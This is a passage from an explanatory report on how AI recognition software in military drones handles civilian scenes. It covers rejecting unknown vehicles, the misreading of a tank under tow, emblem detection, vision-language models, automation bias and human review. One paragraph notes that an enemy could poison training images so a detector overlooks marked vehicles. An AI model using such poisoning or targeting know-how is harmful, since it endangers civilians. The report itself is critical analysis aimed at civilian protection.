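Lee and Kim trained a network on five of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, the standard radar collection, and treated the other five as unknown. Rejecting vehicles with softmax scores below a threshold worked fairly well when the unknown types were two tanks, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. When they swapped the two groups, the scores of known and unknown vehicles overlapped much more.

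The paper's own method uses differences between feature vectors. With a quarter of the training images, one version had an AUROC of 0.81 on the original split and 0.62 after the swap. On the original split, it reached 0.92 with all the images but only 0.57 with 5% of them. A developer who tunes a threshold on bulldozers therefore cannot assume that it will work for other unfamiliar objects, and rejection is less reliable when a class has few training images.

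Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on civilian vehicles in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*. They used thermal images from a US Army collection with nine types of military equipment, a pickup and an SUV. They left the classification network unchanged and added a second network, which scores whether the object belongs to the class the first one chose. The final score is the product of the two networks' scores.

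With the pickup, the SUV and two military types left off the list, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.90, and the classifier named 83% of listed vehicles correctly. In a harder test, the researchers listed only tracked vehicles and treated everything on wheels as unknown. The AUROC fell to 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a well-trained classifier with a plain softmax threshold. A list of tanks and other tracked vehicles is quite realistic, so the lower figure may be the better guide. But most of the unlisted types in that test were military, and the results do not show performance on the pickup and SUV separately.

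Aerial results can look much better. In one test in *RSAJEV* (2026), software that compared images with stored examples separated listed from unlisted kinds of aerial scene with an AUROC of 0.99. But those images showed whole scenes, which offer far more detail than a small vehicle. Cuellar and colleagues shrank their vehicle images to 32 by 32 pixels, which is closer to what a drone records of a distant truck.

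### Why a better network can make a worse mistake

*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) notes that networks that recognise listed objects better also tend to be better at rejecting others. The newest encoder was also the best at rejecting unlisted statues. In the thermal tests, however, when Cuellar and colleagues switched to a deeper network, accuracy on listed vehicles rose by one percentage point but the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.82.

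Chen and colleagues, whose tests on unlisted aircraft and birds were described earlier, suggest this happens because a stronger encoder finds more of what an unlisted aircraft shares with a listed one. The classifier then gives the listed class a higher score. A stronger encoder can still improve rejection on average, because this problem mainly affects near-known unknowns, the objects most like a listed class.

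At its default threshold, the energy score wrongly accepted 98% of the high-confidence unlisted aircraft, while the softmax threshold accepted 87%. Unknown objects that resemble known classes produce strong raw scores, as the excavator did in the example.

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called EGUR-A, which tests whether the chosen class has enough evidence to accept the object. It makes four checks on the object's features:

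- They lie close to training images of the chosen class.
- They lie clearly closer to those images than to images of any other class.
- Most of the nearest training images belong to the chosen class.
- The average of the chosen class is clearly closer than the average of any other.

The weakest result among these checks decides the outcome, so a close match on one cannot make up for failure on another. EGUR-A then combines that result with a residual, which measures how far the object's features differ from the patterns common to all the training images. It weights the two using only listed objects, because developers cannot collect unknown ones in advance.

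The researchers compared the methods on bird photographs, aircraft photographs and a large general collection with 500 listed classes. For a fair comparison, they set every method to reject the same share of listed objects. The last four columns show how many high-confidence unlisted objects each method still accepted.

| Photographs | Listed objects rejected | Softmax threshold | Energy score | Residual alone | EGUR-A |
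|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 33% | 34% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 47% | 7% | 7% |
| General collection | 24% | 85% | 44% | 32% | 34% |

The four checks helped on birds, where EGUR-A accepted far fewer unlisted objects than the residual alone. ViM, the best existing method in the comparison, combines a residual with the raw scores and accepted 25% of the unlisted objects. On the general collection, the residual alone did slightly better than EGUR-A.

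On aircraft, the false acceptance rate fell from 87% with the default softmax threshold to 7% with EGUR-A, but much of the drop came from EGUR-A being stricter. A softmax threshold that rejected 70% of listed aircraft would have cut the rate to 33%, and the residual alone did as well as EGUR-A. EGUR-A accepted and correctly named only 27% of listed aircraft. An army would be unlikely to field a tank recogniser that missed nearly three-quarters of tanks, and relaxing the threshold would make it accept more unlisted objects.

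EGUR-A improved on softmax most clearly among the most confident mistakes. The softmax threshold accepted all the unlisted aircraft with a confidence of at least 99%, while EGUR-A accepted 3% of them. This could matter in practice even if the average improvement is modest. But EGUR-A cannot separate an unlisted object from a listed class when their features completely overlap, and the researchers did not test it on drone or military images.

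### Which civilian scenes rejection can help with

Rejection depends on the object being unlisted, and many of the most dangerous civilian scenes contain only listed objects.

| Scene | What a rejection method can do |
|---|---|
| Tractor or handcart on its own | Report "unknown" instead of a wrong label, if the detector finds it |
| Excavator that resembles a tank | Catch some, but accept others with high confidence |
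| Spade covering five pixels | Reject it, probably along with many real rifles |
| Tank under tow | Accept it as a tank, correctly |
| Family inside an army truck | Accept it as a truck, correctly |
| Family car, when cars are on the list | Accept it as a car, correctly |
| Hunter carrying a rifle | Accept the rifle, correctly |

Better methods do not change the last four rows. Even a perfect method would accept the towed tank every time, because it is a tank. It could still help by marking the tractor as unknown. An analyst who sees an unknown vehicle on the map a few metres ahead of the tank has a reason to open the video, unless the next piece of software treats "unknown" as harmless, as Uber's did.

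An out-of-distribution detector that examined the whole frame might flag a tank behind a tractor as unusual. It might also flag the first tank it processed in a snowy scene, and an analyst could not tell from the score alone which kind of oddity to look for.

Software that classifies behaviour also needs a way to reject activities it does not know. *Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering in Distributed Optical Fiber* describes a simulated fibre-optic alarm system that recognised its listed activities 99.9% of the time. It labelled nearly all drilling, which was not on its list, as a vehicle, with an average confidence of 91%. It labelled nearly all climbing as walking, with an average confidence of 98%. Software whose list included loading explosives but not loading water might similarly mistake a family loading water jugs for people loading explosives.

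### Adding civilian classes

A developer who knows that tractors will appear can add them to the list of classes. Public military datasets seldom include such classes. The dataset built for *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of tampering with training data, has 1,456 images and three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. None of these labels is correct for a farm truck. The benchmark in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* also has three classes, all military, one of which includes "militarized cars".

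Many images of ordinary traffic are available. VisDrone, a public collection of drone footage from Chinese cities and suburbs, contains video and 10,209 images, and its classes include cars, vans, trucks and buses. Liezenga and colleagues found that further training on it consistently improved detection in their aerial military footage but worsened detection from the ground. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced the radar collection of 40 civilian vehicle types that Shaya later used. The paper argues that near-perfect scores on MSTAR do not show that researchers have solved recognition.

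If a developer combines such collections by taking all the military images from one and all the civilian images from another, the network may learn to separate them by the ground instead of the vehicles. It could then score very well in testing but fail where military and civilian vehicles share a road. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR and left only the surroundings, a network still chose the correct vehicle type from 40 options 63% of the time, and one pretrained on radar images did so 68% of the time.

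Filming both kinds of vehicle in the same places reduces this risk. The military footage that Liezenga and colleagues used includes cars and vans as well as tanks, so developers with access to it could test how well software tells them apart. They could also blank out the vehicles, as Shaya did, to check how much the software relies on the background.

A longer list of vehicle types still has gaps. When some types had no training images near the test angle, Shaya's network labelled most images of them as other types, partly because it could not answer "unknown". Shaya suggests recording the angles at which each type appears in the training images, and sending an image to an analyst if its angle is too far from the nearest recorded one. This simple safeguard does not require a better network.

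The names of classes matter too. "Civilian car" describes status as well as appearance, but soldiers drive the same cars. An army that used the label to decide what not to attack would overlook many military vehicles, and its developers might respond by moving cars to the target list. "Car" would be more accurate, but other evidence would be needed to establish who is inside.

Separate tests on civilian scenes would help even if the class list stayed the same, because an average score can hide repeated failures. Alblas and colleagues try to find such patterns faster by using a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, to group test images by their surroundings, and a second model to describe each group. The method picked out weather effects and other artificial disturbances in pictures of dogs, but on military vehicles the descriptions of different groups overlapped. The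 researchers conclude that it could speed up human checking but not replace it. It also cannot find a failure on towed tanks unless the test set includes them.

### Building the missing scenes

Developers can generate synthetic data for scenes they have never filmed. They could render a tractor towing a tank from every angle, in mud or snow, with the cable visible or hidden. UNIDIR notes that synthetic data can fill gaps where no real data exist and exaggerate features that real collections underrepresent, but calls it "not a silver bullet".

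More pictures of towed tanks labelled "tank" would only make the software better at recognising tanks under tow. To detect towing, developers would have to add another label, such as "vehicle under tow", and give the network an image wide enough to include the tractor. This could work for towing, which is visible, but no rendered image can teach software to detect a family hidden by the canvas of an army truck.

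Synthetic images also differ from real ones. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) warns that vehicles in the field may differ significantly from the 3D models used in training. The simulated radar images in SAMPLE, a public dataset, look realistic partly because their makers knew the real vehicles in detail. Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulations of known vehicles, and even these networks did badly on real images until the researchers added noise.

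Thermal images are especially hard to generate artificially. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes software that turns colour images into artificial thermal ones for training vehicle detectors, and notes that the relationship between visible and thermal appearance is "neither direct nor deterministic". A cold engine is one of the best clues that a moving tank is being towed, but an ordinary colour picture does not show engine temperature. The software would have to guess, and if it usually gave moving tanks warm engines, it would train the detector on the wrong pattern for towed ones.

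### Recognising protected emblems

Just Security proposes that the Pentagon give targeting software a pass/fail emblem test, which the software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem, such as the red cross or red crescent, was present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that testers had checked the software against the aid groups and civilian conditions in their area. Many aid groups use their own logos, which the Geneva Conventions do not define as protected emblems. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy.

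Testers would need images taken with the sensors and at the distances the army uses, because a test on clear photographs would be easy to pass and would prove little. With the 20-degree lens at 1,000 metres, a red cross one metre wide covers five or six pixels, and each arm about two. A painted emblem may not show up on a thermal camera if it is the same temperature as the metal around it.

Misuse makes it harder to decide what the software should do when it finds an emblem. If a red cross always prevented a strike, an enemy could protect ammunition trucks by painting crosses on them, but ignoring emblems because some are false would leave real ambulances without the protection of their markings. Just Security accepts the risk of misuse but argues that an enemy's crimes do not remove an attacker's duty to protect civilians.

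The software could instead withhold its recommendation until a person had checked the vehicle. If 5% of vehicles with a red cross near a front were carrying weapons, attacking every vehicle with the emblem would hit 19 that were using it properly for each one that was misusing it. A check is therefore well worth the delay. The share carrying weapons could rise if fighters learned that the emblem delayed attacks, but even then the software should not treat the emblem as a sign of hostility.

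An enemy might also add doctored images to the training data to make a detector overlook any vehicle with a particular mark, even a mark unrelated to any protected emblem. An army that trains its software on public war footage would need to check where the images came from as well as what they show.

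## A second look by scene-reading models and by people

No rejection method can identify that a tank is being towed. That takes a second look at the whole scene, either by software that can describe how objects relate to each other or by a person who checks the video before anyone fires.

### From a list of objects to a sentence

Much like a recogniser, a vision-language model first turns an image into numbers that describe its parts. It feeds these numbers, along with a question such as "What is happening on this road?", into a language model, which writes an answer. The model learned about tractors, tanks and towing from many pictures and texts, so it can describe a tractor pulling a tank even if its training data never showed the two together. An analyst can then ask the model who is probably driving.

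The model still uses softmax, but over tens of thousands of word pieces instead of a handful of classes. It can therefore answer "I can't tell", though whether it does so when it should depends on its training. When the image is poor, the model may rely on which objects usually appear together. Tractors mostly pull trailers, so it might report a blurred tank behind a tractor as a trailer. That mistake would protect the farmer, but the same tendency could lead the model to report a spade in a ruined street as a rifle.

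Questions can also mislead the model. "How many crew are in the tank?" assumes that there is a crew. "Who controls the tank?" is better, but the picture supports only part of an answer. It shows a tractor and a tank moving together, so it is reasonable to infer that a farmer is driving the tractor, but not where the farmer is taking the tank.

### How well the models read aerial scenes

People still far outperformed a leading model on *SpatialUAV* (June 2026), a test with 4,331 questions about drone images and video, divided into 14 tasks. People averaged 89.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 50.2, and random guessing would score 14.4. On the two tasks about the meaning of what a single image shows, people scored above 99 and GPT-5.4 scored 41 and 33. OpenAI has since released better models, so the gap has probably narrowed.

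Small models have improved quickly too. *OpenFlyV2* (October 2026) describes a model that runs on the drone and performs about as well as GPT-5.5 on five kinds of aerial task. When asked to find an object from a description, it drew an acceptable box around the object 67.1% of the time, compared with 61.6% for GPT-5.5. Its distance estimates were off by 47 metres on average, compared with 53 metres for GPT-5.5. Errors that affect both vehicles equally would partly cancel out, but a tow cable is only a few metres long, so a system could not safely detect towing from distance estimates like these alone.

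The clips of Ukrainian farmers are among the most famous of the war, and a model trained on internet data has probably seen some of them with captions, so it may answer questions about them from memory and appear more capable than it is. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026) reduces this problem by adding drone images taken after its previous release and delaying publication of the answers. It tested 30 models on 35,491 questions, but these come from only ten scenes, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model copes with a place where something odd is happening.

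Most of the relations in such tests are geometric. *Embodied-BenchClaw* (2026) describes a test with 5,000 aerial questions about which objects are visible, how many there are, how they are arranged and which are nearer. Models did much worse when they answered without the image, so they were not just guessing from the wording. They had particular trouble with questions that required selecting several objects. A tow involves at least two objects, and "the tractor is in front of the tank" would correctly describe their arrangement but omit that the tractor is towing the tank.

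Another gap is that earlier drone-view tests mostly use aerial images alone, according to *AeroGround* (2026), which pairs aerial images with images taken from the ground. A roadside picture could show the cable and the driver's clothes, but a drone crew will seldom have one.

Public scores are hard to find for two of the judgments that matter most here: whether one vehicle is pulling another, and whether a person seen from above is armed. Testers could measure both with pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as the same person holding the same spade in a vegetable garden and beside a trench, or the same scene with a tractor swapped for an army recovery vehicle. If the answer changes from "spade" to "rifle" when only the background changes, the model is relying on the background. The same method could show whether the model labels men as armed more often than women, or people in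 some clothing more often than others.

### What a drone can run by itself

*OpenFlyV2* has a small language part, and its whole vision-language core has about 0.8 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. At two bytes each, these take up 1.6 gigabytes of memory. One model that *OpenFlyV2* outperformed has 9 billion parameters and would need 18 gigabytes. The largest models run in data centres, so a drone can use them only over a data link.

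According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the Nvidia module that investigators found in Russian drones costs several hundred dollars and is widely available from resellers. Computers of this kind could probably run a small scene-reading model, though perhaps not on every frame of video.

A model on the drone could also help when the link is poor. "A tractor is pulling a tank" takes fewer than 40 bytes, while a second of video at 4 megabits per second takes 500,000. The drone should send at least one still image with the sentence so that an analyst can check it, preferably an image wide enough to include the tractor. If jamming cuts the link altogether, the model can only change what the drone does next, so somebody must decide before launch whether "a tractor is pulling a tank" is a reason to hold fire.

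### Whether any training can cover what people do

A common objection to autonomous weapons is that no finite set of examples can cover human conduct. The arithmetic supports this. With 100 kinds of object and 20 ways for two of them to relate, such as towing, carrying or hiding, there are 100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 possible scenes, before counting weather, camera angle or a third object. Nobody will film all of these, and people keep inventing new ones, sometimes in response to the weapons.

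The technical part of the argument resembles Holland Michel's case that autonomous systems will fail in ways nobody can foresee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) applies it to proposals to move autonomous targeting from air defence into cities and ground combat. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of autonomous weapons.

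Part of the argument doesn't depend on the scenes being rare. A thousand more videos of towing would not help software tell a farmer delivering a tank to the army from one selling it for scrap, because the difference is in what they plan to do with it.

Defenders of broad models can argue that a model able to recognise tractors, tanks and towing separately doesn't need to have seen all 200,000 combinations, just as a person can immediately recognise a tractor towing a tank without having seen it before. Vision-language models already describe many scenes that nobody listed. Their reliability from the air, in bad weather and with few pixels has to be tested, and the results have been changing every few months.

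Another reply is that people misread the same scenes. Trained analysts took water containers in Kabul for explosives, and people judged the farm workers' van at Barisha hostile. If the choice is between an imperfect machine and an imperfect crew, the machine's failure to cover every case doesn't settle which will kill fewer civilians. The summary of El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, notes that the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons without human involvement, while some experts argue that such weapons are safer.

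Comparing software with people is the right test, but the comparison has to include the number of decisions as well as the error rate. If software makes half as many mistakes per strike but lets an army carry out ten times as many strikes, it will make five times as many mistakes. Drones running the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. A fair trial would give people and software the same footage, mostly of ordinary life, and the same amount of time.

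The open-endedness argument therefore shows that nobody can certify a system as safe in every civilian scene, though not that machines must do worse than people. It also shows that some judgments need information from outside the image, which human review is supposed to supply.

### What people do with a machine's advice

People can rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, which researchers call automation bias, or reject its advice when they should take it, which they call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm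 or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after advice, and about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less to judge from. People with very little background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. But participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, or 53%, barely better than tossing a coin, so taking advice would have seemed sensible to many of them.

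Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the other group did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

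The study also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This rejection rate is probably too high, because it seems to include many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The comparison group's results cover 1,592 trials, close to the roughly 1,580 that 702 people would produce by doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45% of them.

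The cadets' results are encouraging, but a real analyst's job differs in ways that could make automation bias worse. Participants always gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst who opens a video because software has flagged a tank sees the label first. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, when people fail to act because a machine raises no alert, as might happen if a detector treated the tractor as background. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their test of bias because the aircraft's hidden features made the advice impossible to verify, and a pilot looking at a five-pixel car has much the same problem.

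Crews have contributed to accidents both by relying on automated systems and by rejecting their output. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn say the crews' established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings helped to cause them. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Telling crews to trust the machine less would have helped in the Patriot accidents but done harm aboard the Vincennes.

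Better software doesn't remove the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 500 correct "tank" labels in a row has little reason to check the video of the next tank, even though it may be under tow.

### When a reviewer adds information

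Reviewers help most when they have something the software did not, such as the full-size video instead of the shrunken frame, footage from ten minutes earlier, a thermal image, or a phone call to a unit that knows farmers are clearing the field. Reviewers who have only the same blurred picture and the machine's label tend to agree with the label, even when it is wrong.

In an earlier example, 100 of 10,000 vehicles were military. The software identified 95 of them but also mistook 198 civilian vehicles for military ones. The table adds two hypothetical reviewers.

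| Review | Military vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Same picture and label; dismisses 10% of false alarms | 95 | 178 | 35% |
| Extra evidence; dismisses 80% of false alarms and 5% of real targets | 90 | 40 | 69% |

With either reviewer, the army could say that a human had approved every target. But even the better reviewer would approve 40 civilian vehicles as targets, so one person's approval is not enough where most vehicles are civilian.

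Reviewing all 293 reports would also take time, almost 15 hours at three minutes each. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account based on existing technology, an analyst has three minutes to check a man's risk score. The analyst skips some of the evidence and accepts the score. A drone then films four people loading what the software labels as large boxes or crates, and the analyst concludes that the cargo is probably linked to recent attacks. The story shows how a hurried approval at one stage can affect how evidence is interpreted at the next, though it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

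Accounts of how long reviews took conflict. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, repeat reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong, and point instead to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. A longer review will not help much if the rules let people approve a target on weak evidence.

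The scale of the strikes in Iran is better established. Stanley (2026), in Pentagon testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, said that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks. Shoker and Dorsey put the period at 38 days, or about 342 targets a day. Checking each target independently for half an hour would take 171 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The US military could find 21 people, so the speed of the campaign did not by itself make careful review impossible. The reviewers would also need up-to-date information and the authority to stop a strike.

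No good public comparison between current versions of Maven and analysts exists yet. The Pentagon accuracy figures that Bloomberg published date from 2024, and newer claims mostly concern speed. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the targeting performance of a 2003 cell of more than 2,000. These staffing figures don't show how many civilian vehicles either group mistook for targets. Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should evaluate the model together with its users, its data and the pace of operations, since a model that does well on a benchmark may do badly when people have seconds to act on its output.

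Congress has started to examine the problem. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a Washington hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This appears to be the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses there included people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, and the organisers added The New York Times' article on the Zaporizhzhia drone to the record.

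Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* notes that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons but not software that recommends targets to a commander. The directive would therefore apply to a drone that attacked the towed tank autonomously, but not to a map that led a commander to attack it. A Senate draft would add rules on autonomous weapons and have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says it is uncertain whether Congress will pass the draft. The study could be useful, because analysts who rarely identify vehicles themselves may lose the ability to catch the software's mistakes.

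### Software that looks for civilians

Recognition software can also search for reasons not to attack. Lewis and Ilachinski proposed this in 2022. Besides recognising protected emblems, which the Australian military had already tried in the field, they suggested three kinds of alert:

- People have appeared near the target while the crew was concentrating on the target itself.
- Something has changed since the army estimated the likely civilian harm, such as new cars outside a building.
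- The vehicle the crew is now following is not the one it started with.

An alert about people nearby could work for the towed tank even if the software couldn't recognise towing, because the software would only have to find a person, or an unexplained vehicle, a few metres from the target. It would miss a family under the canvas of an army truck, and its alert might come too late for people who walk into view after a missile launch, unless the crew can still steer the missile away. Comparing old and new images might have revealed the wall and play area at Minab, if someone had supplied a recent image and read the alert.

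False alarms are more acceptable in software of this kind than in software that selects targets. Suppose civilians are present at 100 of 1,000 planned strikes, and the software detects them at 90 of these but also raises an alert at 180 of the other 900. Only a third of its alerts are correct, about the same as for the target recogniser in the table. But a false alert here leads to a delay and another look, whereas a false target report can lead to someone's death. The main danger is that people stop paying attention to the alerts, as they reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence before Minab.

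In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no sign that militaries were acquiring technology mainly to protect civilians. Since then, according to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon says its civilian protection centre has developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and it measures time, not how many schools or farmers the software found. Shoker and Dorsey also argue that if technology makes an extra precaution feasible, an army that has the technology may be legally obliged to take it, which may matter more in the long run.

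### Limits on targets, places and times

Governments could also restrict what autonomous weapons may attack, where, and for how long. Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), given to an Irish parliamentary committee, called for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Such limits would make civilians much safer in some of the scenes from Ukraine, but none would easily resolve the case of the towed tank.

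If a rule allowed autonomous attacks only on tanks and other equipment that is military by nature, it would prohibit attacks on family cars, shoppers and the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia. It would still allow an attack on a tank being towed by a tractor, because the rule concerns the type of object, not who has it.

A rule limiting where a system may attack would protect a farmer who tows a tank well behind the front, as long as the permitted zone is up to date. The Russians left Mala Rogan at the end of March 2022, and a zone drawn a few days earlier might still have included the field. The group that took a tank at Slatyne was under shelling, in the kind of place where such a rule would permit attacks. The choice of place also matters more than having a limit at all. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was, by Meduza's account, limited by both target type and place.

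A time limit on flights reduces the risk only if someone checks the road again before each launch, so that a drone on a half-hour flight relies on information less than half an hour old. If one civilian tow enters a zone every ten days on average, the chance of one entering is 0.2% during a half-hour flight and 4% during a ten-hour flight. Without new checks, 20 drones flying for half an hour each, one after another, face the same total risk as one drone flying for ten hours.

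A rule about what surrounds the target would deal with the tow more directly. For example, a drone might have to hold fire whenever its software detects a person or an unidentified vehicle within 20 metres of a tank. This would protect the tractor driver if the software detected either the driver or the tractor. It would also spare many tanks with soldiers walking beside them, and an enemy could exploit it by driving a tractor in front of a column. At Slatyne the rule would have protected Kychuk and his friends as they rode away on the T-80, but also Russian soldiers riding on one.
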